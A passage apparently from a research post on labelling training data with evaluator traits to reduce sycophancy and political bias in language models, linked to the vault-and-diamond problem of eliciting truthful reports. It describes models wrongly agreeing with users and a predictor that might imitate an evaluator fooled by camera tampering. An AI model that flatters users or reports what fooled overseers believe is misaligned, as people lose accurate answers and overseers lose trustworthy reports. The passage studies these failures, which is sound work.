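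After training, Harris and colleagues set the stated value to zero, a value the model had never seen. The model wrongly agreed with the user 21.6 percent of the time, compared with 47.9 percent for a model trained without the labels. Its accuracy was 73.8 percent, compared with 51.5 percent for the other model. But the labels worked well in only six of the nine runs. In the other three, the model kept agreeing with users about as much as before.

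A second experiment trained a model on politically slanted articles, each labelled with its slant, and then asked it for unbiased ones. Its articles were even-handed 64.8 percent of the time, compared with 49.8 percent when the training articles had no labels. The original model was even-handed 82 percent of the time before this training, so the labels prevented only part of the added bias.

For consistency checks, people could label each training answer with the checks it had to pass, then ask for the answer that would pass every possible check by someone who knew everything. A simulator of such a person would have to give the predictor's best account of the world, which is what a direct translator reports. But it is difficult to get the model to imagine the right person. In the addition experiment, some of the training rewards already favoured the truth, and the model only had to continue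 a trend towards evaluators who cared less about agreement. In the vault, people could train on evaluators with one camera, two cameras or ten, but never on one who could detect every kind of tampering. The model might continue that trend to an evaluator who knows what happened to the diamond, or only to one with very many cameras.
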